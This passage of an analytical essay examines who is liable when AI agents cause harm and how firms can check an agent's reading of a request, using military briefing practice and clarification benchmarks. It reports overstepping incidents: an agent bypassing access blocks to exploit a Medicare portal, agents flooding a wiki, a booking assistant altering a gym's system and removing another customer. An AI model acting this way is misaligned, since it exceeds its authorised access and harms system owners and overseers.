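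The money can compensate a victim even if the agent is indifferent to losing it, so this proposal doesn't depend on the dispute about deterrence. But copying the Roman limit would give the owner less reason to take care. Suppose a database failure costs customers $400,000, and $10,000 of extra supervision would reduce the chance of a failure from 5% to 1%. A firm liable for the full amount saves an expected 0.04 × $400,000 = $16,000, so it should be willing to pay for the supervision. If its liability is limited to a $50,000 fund, it saves an expected $2,000 and probably won't pay for it.

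Insurance would avoid that result if the policy covered the whole loss and the premium fell for firms that supervised their agents well. Insurers would need good records of agents' mistakes to set the premium. They would also have to allow for many claims at once, because thousands of firms may use copies of the same model with the same flaw.

Some agents may have no identifiable owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Their precedent is the maritime practice of suing a ship. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can have the ship seized and sold to pay the claim. A copy of a program may be worth nothing at auction, so a court would need to reach the agent's money or its registration.

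Arbel and colleagues go further and propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A digital certificate would prove that an action was the company's, so investigators could trace it to the owners. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents in charge to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since others might waste the company's money or computing power. Companies whose agents chose badly would run out of both. Each surviving company would behave like a single agent and avoid legal damages, because paying them would use up its resources.

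That forecast assumes that agents will have lasting goals and guard resources to pursue them. This fits an AI system that runs a business for years better than one that moves a database overnight and then stops. An A-corp would also give an agent with bad goals money to pursue them. For ordinary jobs, it is simpler to hold the assigning firm responsible.

### The firm and the user

Courts and tribunals have already started holding companies responsible for what their automated systems do. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for false information from its chatbot. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission. Blycha and colleagues also discuss *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case in which a company was bound by its algorithm's trades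 although no human had authorised or foreseen them individually.

The supplier may also be held to account. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California let a plaintiff pursue the claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. On 16 November 2026, the State of California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about safety.

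Leibo and colleagues worry that owners will escape liability by arguing that they couldn't foresee what their agents would do. Blycha and colleagues think this defence is weak, because the law generally asks whether someone could foresee the *kind* of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Anyone who has read about agents deleting live databases can foresee that an agent might delete one, so the defence becomes weaker as more incidents are published.

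Liability is less clear when the loss is small. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, describes a report about an AI assistant that a person used to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't explicitly approved and the assistant couldn't undo.

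The user benefited, the developer built the assistant, and the gym's system let it make the changes, so one could make a case against any of them. But nobody is likely to sue over a place in a gym class, and the displaced customer might never have learned why they lost theirs. If agents cause many losses of this size, most won't lead to lawsuits.

It is unsettled whether firms should be liable for an agent's damage even when they took reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues warn that such *strict liability* could discourage firms from using agents at all if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. But it would spare victims from having to prove what the firm should have known. With or without strict liability, holding the firm liable gives its staff a reason to restrict the agent's access and check its work, even if the threat of liability does not make the agent itself more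 careful.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how slow this can be even when only one company is involved. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the agent "had been asked to research medical spending". This gives the subject of the task but not its wording, so it doesn't show whether anyone had told the agent to use only public data.

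The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute, and the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page says it reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks. An access block marks a limit even if the request doesn't mention one, so a competent stranger would have had some warning.

According to OpenAI's later email, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface. It read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

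| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cyber security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
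| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

Most of the delay before the email occurred because OpenAI had not noticed the incident. It found the incident while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. If this was a training run, no penalty could have corrected the model at the time, because nobody knew about the intrusion. OpenAI's monitoring did better in another case on 20 September, when an agent meant to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

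A further 29 days passed between the internal record and the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI had sent the email to a public address for security tips, and the government then took nine days to get the news to the Prime Minister's office.

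Kwon answered for OpenAI at the Australian inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, declined to appear. In his opening statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Kwon said that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". An army officer could not escape responsibility for an overreach by saying that nobody had ordered it, and Kwon did not try to. He apologised and accepted that the response had not been good enough.

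The company also said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing records for similar incidents, and it promised to notify affected organisations immediately in future. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. OpenAI had both developed and used the agent, so nobody had to work out which copy was involved, who owned it or who had supplied it to decide who should appear.

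Australia depended on OpenAI to report itself. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might not have been discovered without the email. In another episode, OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had written to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the omission the day after outside researchers described roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki.

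Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report cyber security incidents involving AI, and OpenAI said it would welcome one. A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that unless the law also required companies to look for such incidents.

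## Checking an interpretation before acting on it

A commander can learn before an attack that a subordinate has misread the order. Armies have subordinates explain the order back, explain the plan they have made from it, and then practise the plan. These checks can expose a misreading whatever caused it, so they might also expose one by an AI agent, provided that somebody has time to listen.

### Confirmation brief, backbrief and rehearsal

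The *confirmation brief* usually takes place very soon after the commander issues the order, before subordinates have gone far with their own planning. Each subordinate states the commander's intent, their own task and its purpose, and how their mission relates to the others. According to Chief Executive's *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said*, this should take a few minutes per person, typically in front of a map or terrain model. The Marine Corps holds the brief later. In Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, the subordinate also explains how they intend to accomplish the mission, which lets the commander find gaps in the subordinate's plan and conflicts with the commander's own.

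If the battalion commander repeats the order back only as "seize the bridge by 0600", the brigade commander learns that his subordinate has missed the purpose. But if the battalion commander repeats the whole order word for word, the brigade commander learns very little, because two officers can both say "secure" and mean different things. Shattuck says in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* that the potential for misunderstanding is great when a commander and subordinate understand a term differently and neither knows it.

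In a *backbrief*, the subordinate explains a finished plan. *Types of Rehearsals*, an older US Army training newsletter, also uses the word for the earlier conversation. It recommends that subordinates stay at the briefing until they can name every specified and implied task, identify the critical ones and restate their mission. After planning, they return to tell the commander how they will carry out the mission, ideally at a spot overlooking the ground. The brigade commander might then notice that nobody has mentioned the demolition charges, or that the attack opens with artillery fire on the bridge.

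In a *rehearsal*, people act out the plan. The U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* describes participants fighting through the plan in real time, generally without repeating what the order and the briefs have covered. *Rehearsal Scripts* recommends giving subordinates time to finish their own planning first, so that they have assigned the specified tasks and can resolve problems they found in the higher headquarters' order. Rehearsals are good at exposing clashes between plans. For example, the engineer who has to inspect the bridge and the company that has to clear the high ground may need the same road at 0540, although each plan sounded fine in its own backbrief. A rehearsal won't expose a limit that everyone has forgotten or an enemy move that nobody acts out.

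Many units rehearse only by talking through their plans. *Types of Rehearsals* reports that 38% of the task forces at the Army's combat training centres used backbriefs as their only rehearsal, although backbriefs reveal fewer problems than physical practice. *Backbriefs*, a field manual appendix, makes the same criticism and warns commanders not to assume that the officer planning the artillery has understood them. These are trainers' judgments, but Shattuck's experiment supports them. His company commanders had briefed their plans back and still diverged from their commanders when the situation changed.

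### Practising surprises together

Shattuck turned that experiment into a training method that needs little more than a video camera and an order from higher headquarters. The unit's executive officer, its second-in-command, takes the investigator's place and writes three to five situation reports about events the plan didn't foresee. As in the experiment, the commander and the subordinates separately say how the subordinates should respond. They all explain their reasoning on video, then watch the recordings together while the executive officer helps them find the differences.

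Shattuck wants the executive officer to check more than whether the actions match. Two officers may choose the same move while disagreeing about doctrine or about how far to depart from a written order, and that disagreement will matter next time. He predicts dramatic improvement in units with a healthy command climate, but his experiment put each battalion through the exercise only once, so it can't show whether officers did better afterwards.

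A firm could run the exercise with an AI agent. The manager writes the request to move the database, including its purpose, and the agent writes a plan. A colleague who knows the firm's systems invents the surprises, such as the new server filling up when the copy is four-fifths done, the copy finishing five hours early, or an unknown program connecting to the old database at midnight. The manager writes down an answer to each before seeing the agent's. The agent gets each surprise in a fresh session, preferably with simulated servers to act on, because a model's stated response may differ from its actions.

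The colleague can also test the agent's consistency by giving it the same surprise ten times, which would be impractical with a company commander. Unlike an officer, though, the agent won't remember the discussion afterwards unless somebody adds the result to its instructions. The firm would also have to repeat the exercise when the developer replaced the model.

The choice of colleague matters a good deal. The manager and the agent may both overlook the rule against touching billing at the end of the month, but someone from finance might test it by setting one of the surprises on the 30th.

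### Questions, plans and permissions

For everyday jobs, firms need a quicker check. An agent can ask questions, much as the battalion calls the brigade about a radio frequency. It can also list the tasks it has derived and wait for approval, as in a backbrief.

The firm can also limit the agent's permissions so that a wrong inference does little harm. If the agent's account can't delete anything on the old server, the agent can't destroy the only good copy there, however it interprets "move". Some products combine permissions with approval. Gumloop's *Human in the loop*, the documentation for a commercial agent-building service, describes settings that make an agent pause for a person's approval before it sends an email or deletes a record. The type of action triggers the pause, so the agent stops even when it hasn't detected a problem.

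### How much asking helps

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured what agents gain from being able to ask questions. They took tasks from three existing benchmarks, covering office work, programming and the use of connected online tools, and had a language model delete one or two pieces of information from each request. They then ran agents on the altered requests to see whether the missing information mattered, and kept 285 of the requests. In the main experiment, agents attempted each request six times, three of them with the ability to ask the user questions. A language model that knew the deleted information played the user.

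These are the results of four of the five models on the 100 requests that involved online tools. A model succeeded on a request if at least one of its three attempts did.

| Model | Full request | Gaps, no questions | Gaps, questions allowed | Runs in which it asked | Questions per run, when it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 1.73 |
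| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 1.05 |

Asking for clarification recovered between 43% and 67% of the performance the models had lost. But the researchers chose the jobs and the deletions partly by how agents performed on them, which raises the figures in the first column and lowers those in the second. The figures therefore don't show how often gaps in ordinary requests cause failure.

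Agents asked clarifying questions less often when programming. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and its score stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

A language model acting as judge faulted the wording or form of the questions in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included any, compared with 45% for Gemini 3 Flash. The usual fault was packing several questions into one. That standard seems harsh, since a busy manager might well prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions. The judge also flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions.

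*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents seek the user's approval as well as whether they ask questions. Its 516 tasks use nine simulated everyday apps, including shopping, email and payments. Some tasks are ambiguous, some turn out to be impossible, and some require the user's approval under certain conditions, such as when a price has risen. The remaining 210 tasks combine two or three of these difficulties. A language model again plays the user, answering from a fixed list of questions and answers and deflecting everything else. The researchers checked 312 of its replies and found four mistakes.

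To succeed, an agent had to finish the task and ask everything on the list. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 48.6% overall and 35.7% on the combined tasks. It succeeded on 60.8% of the approval tasks and 50.0% of the ambiguous ones. The approval result may overstate its ability to judge when to ask, because the user can state in the request when to check back. An agent told to confirm any price rise doesn't have to work out that a price rise is a reason to stop.

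GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of the tasks when the user refused to answer its questions, 41.8% when it had to ask for what the user knew, and 78.1% when it had all of that information from the start. Being able to ask therefore raised its completion rate by less than half as much as having the information from the start did.

In successful runs, agents asked all the necessary questions. In failed runs, they asked only 37% to 40% of them, and more than half of the questions they did ask were not on the list of necessary ones. Some agents never noticed the problem, while others noticed it and invented an answer. Even after asking a good question, an agent might forget part of the original request once it had the reply, or ask several things at once and match the answers to the wrong questions. These failures give the judge in LHAW some justification.

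### Choosing the question

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, tried to make agents ask fewer and better questions. An agent acts by filling in a tool's parameters, rather like the boxes on a form. Their method lists the ways the agent could fill in the form, estimates how certain each one is, and scores each possible question:

**score = expected certainty after the answer − certainty now − penalty for repetition**

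Suppose a tool for copying databases needs a destination, and the firm has bought two new servers. If everything else is settled, the agent assigns each server a 50% probability. A clear answer would raise one of them to 100%, so asking scores 0.5. Each earlier question about the same input subtracts 0.5 from the score. If the manager replies "the new one, obviously", the probabilities stay the same, but asking again scores zero. Under the published settings, the agent would then stop asking and pick a server.

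A sensible person would ask again, because copying customer data to the wrong machine could cause serious harm. The score includes the annoyance of repetition but not the damage from a wrong guess. The expected-loss model for the footbridge counted that damage separately.

Suri and colleagues tested the method on ClarifyBench, their collection of roughly 650 to 700 requests (the published total and the counts by type disagree) involving documents, vehicles, shares, travel and files. Some of the requests are ambiguous or impossible. On the ambiguous ones, GPT-4o made 59.7% of the required tool calls correctly with the new method and asked 1.39 questions per task. With an ordinary option to ask, it asked more questions, 2.68 per task, but made only 42.9% of the calls correctly. The researchers did not test agents that couldn't ask, so the results don't show how much the questions themselves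 contributed. Even with the new method, GPT-4o asked about one question per task when the request was already complete.

### Gaps the agent never suspects

An agent asks only about gaps it notices. It notices a missing destination because it has to fill in that parameter, but there is probably no parameter for a rule against touching certain systems at the end of the month. The agent can therefore fill in every parameter, be fully certain of the values, and still break that rule.

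On LHAW's online-tool jobs with a missing constraint, the option to ask raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 36.7% to 77.5%. In AM-Bench, agents hardly ever asked about missing restrictions, so answering their questions would have added only an estimated 3.2 points. These results are compatible because the two benchmarks delete different things. LHAW's constraints include thresholds and criteria, such as what makes someone a "top" customer. An agent can't rank customers without choosing a criterion, so it has a reason to ask. AM-Bench deletes prohibitions, and an agent can finish a job without knowing about them.

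Coding agents have similar trouble noticing missing information. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, report that leading models scored 75% to 89% with full information and 4% to 24% when they had to detect the gaps themselves. Reinforcement learning that rewarded well-judged requests for help improved a mid-sized model, so training can help.

An agent can also notice a gap and still fail the task. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is a study of agents that answer questions by searching. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, a hint in the prompt raised ten models' average score for detecting ambiguity from 45.3% to 64.9%, but accuracy on the whole task rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Models succeeded at 93.4% of the ambiguous points when they searched and then asked, but at only 51.9%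 when they searched repeatedly and then guessed, which was slightly worse than guessing straight away. The points where agents chose to ask may have been easier, so asking may not account for all of that difference.

A plan submitted for approval has an advantage over a question here, because the manager can notice the problem. The manager may not think of the month-end rule when typing the request, but is quite likely to remember it on reading "23:00: switch the billing program to the new server". The plan has to be that specific, because a manager who reads only "redirect dependent services" will probably agree without remembering the rule. This is a good reason to make an executor name its implied tasks, as the Army newsletter recommends, instead of asking whether it has understood.

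### The person who reads the plans

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking a question: it interrupts a person, it delays the work until the person replies, and too many questions make people lose confidence in the agent. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was sitting beside it, waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and its score rose by 16.7 points, or about 0.13 points per question. The 142 additional questions it asked the available user added only about 0.06 points each.

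The agent evidently adjusts to what it hears about a person's time. But the users in LHAW, ClarifyBench and AppWorld-UL were all language models, which don't get bored, so these experiments can't measure *approval fatigue*, the tendency to approve requests with less and less attention as they pile up. It is still a plausible worry, since the officers in Wong and Gerras's study invented counselling dates despite three sign-offs.

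A manager who sets aside an hour a day to review plans can give twelve plans five minutes each. If the firm's agents start producing 200 plans a day, that hour allows only 18 seconds per plan, even if the manager never tires.

Suppose *e* is the chance that a plan contains a serious mistake, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* the loss it would cause and *r* the cost of the review. A review is worth having if

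***e* × *d* × *L* > *r***

If the database plan has a 2% chance of containing a mistake that would cost $400,000, and a reviewer catches half of such mistakes (*d* = 50%), reviewing it is worth $4,000, far more than ten minutes of a manager's time. At the same rates, reviewing a change to a meeting-room booking that could cost $50 is worth 50 cents. If many trivial requests reduce *d* to 5%, reviewing the database plan is worth only $400, so the firm would be safer if it let the agent book rooms without asking.

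An agent can take hundreds of actions in the time a person needs to read about one, so requiring approval for every action would remove most of the reason for using an agent. Approving a plan once is quicker, but the agent may depart from it when something unexpected happens overnight. A second model could compare each action with the approved plan at the agent's speed. It would catch some departures, but like the first model, it could not apply the month-end rule unless somebody had given it the rule.

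### Checking the database move

Suppose the manager makes the request at 4 p.m. on the 30th and goes home at 6 p.m. The agent can ask questions until then. Afterwards it can only wait or guess, and if a lease ends at midnight, waiting until morning may mean missing the deadline. The agent should therefore start by inspecting both servers with read-only access, so that most of its questions come up while the manager is there to answer them.

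| Check | Likely to expose | Could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent restates the request and its purpose at 4:05 | The firm has two new servers, and the manager wants to keep the old copy for a week | Anything neither of them thinks to mention |
| After inspecting the servers, it submits a plan at 5:00 that names every system it will change | The month-end rule, if the manager reads the line about billing | A program that left no trace in the settings or records |
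| It tries the move on a copy | Too little disk space, incompatible software, a longer outage than sales will accept | A program that connects only at night |
| Its account can't delete or alter anything on the old server | No misunderstanding, but it protects the original data | Damage from changes the job requires, such as redirecting the website |

The last row also shows the limit of permissions. The agent can't do its job without being able to redirect programs, but redirecting the wrong one could stop the invoices. The firm could give it access to the website's settings and not to billing, but somebody would have to know that billing needed protection. The firm can set a broader limit without knowing about any particular danger, by requiring approval for every change that the agent can't undo.

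The manager might reasonably let the agent copy and test the data overnight but leave the redirection until morning, when somebody is there to watch. If the lease does end at midnight, the manager has to stay late or accept more risk.

### In place of background and punishment

Checking makes up for an agent's missing background to the extent that somebody in the conversation has it. A manager who knows the firm well and reads a specific plan carefully can supply much of what the agent lacks, but one who started last week can approve a plan that anyone in finance would have stopped. AppWorld-UL suggests that even with a well-informed user, asking works much less well than already knowing the answer. A firm that uses agents regularly would do better to give them the answers it already has than to make them ask every time.

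Checks can also partly replace the threat of punishment, since they catch careless work before it causes harm. Officers who expect a backbrief may plan more carefully, at least under the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock identified, but none of the experiments here tested whether an agent does the same when it expects a review. Until someone shows that it does, a firm should rely on reviews only to catch mistakes.

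Requiring approval for a plan makes the reviewer responsible for being careful, and the reviewer can be punished in the ordinary way. If a manager approved a plan that said "switch billing at 23:00", it is fair to ask them why. It is much less fair if that line was one of 200 approvals that day, and punishing the manager then won't make the next review better.
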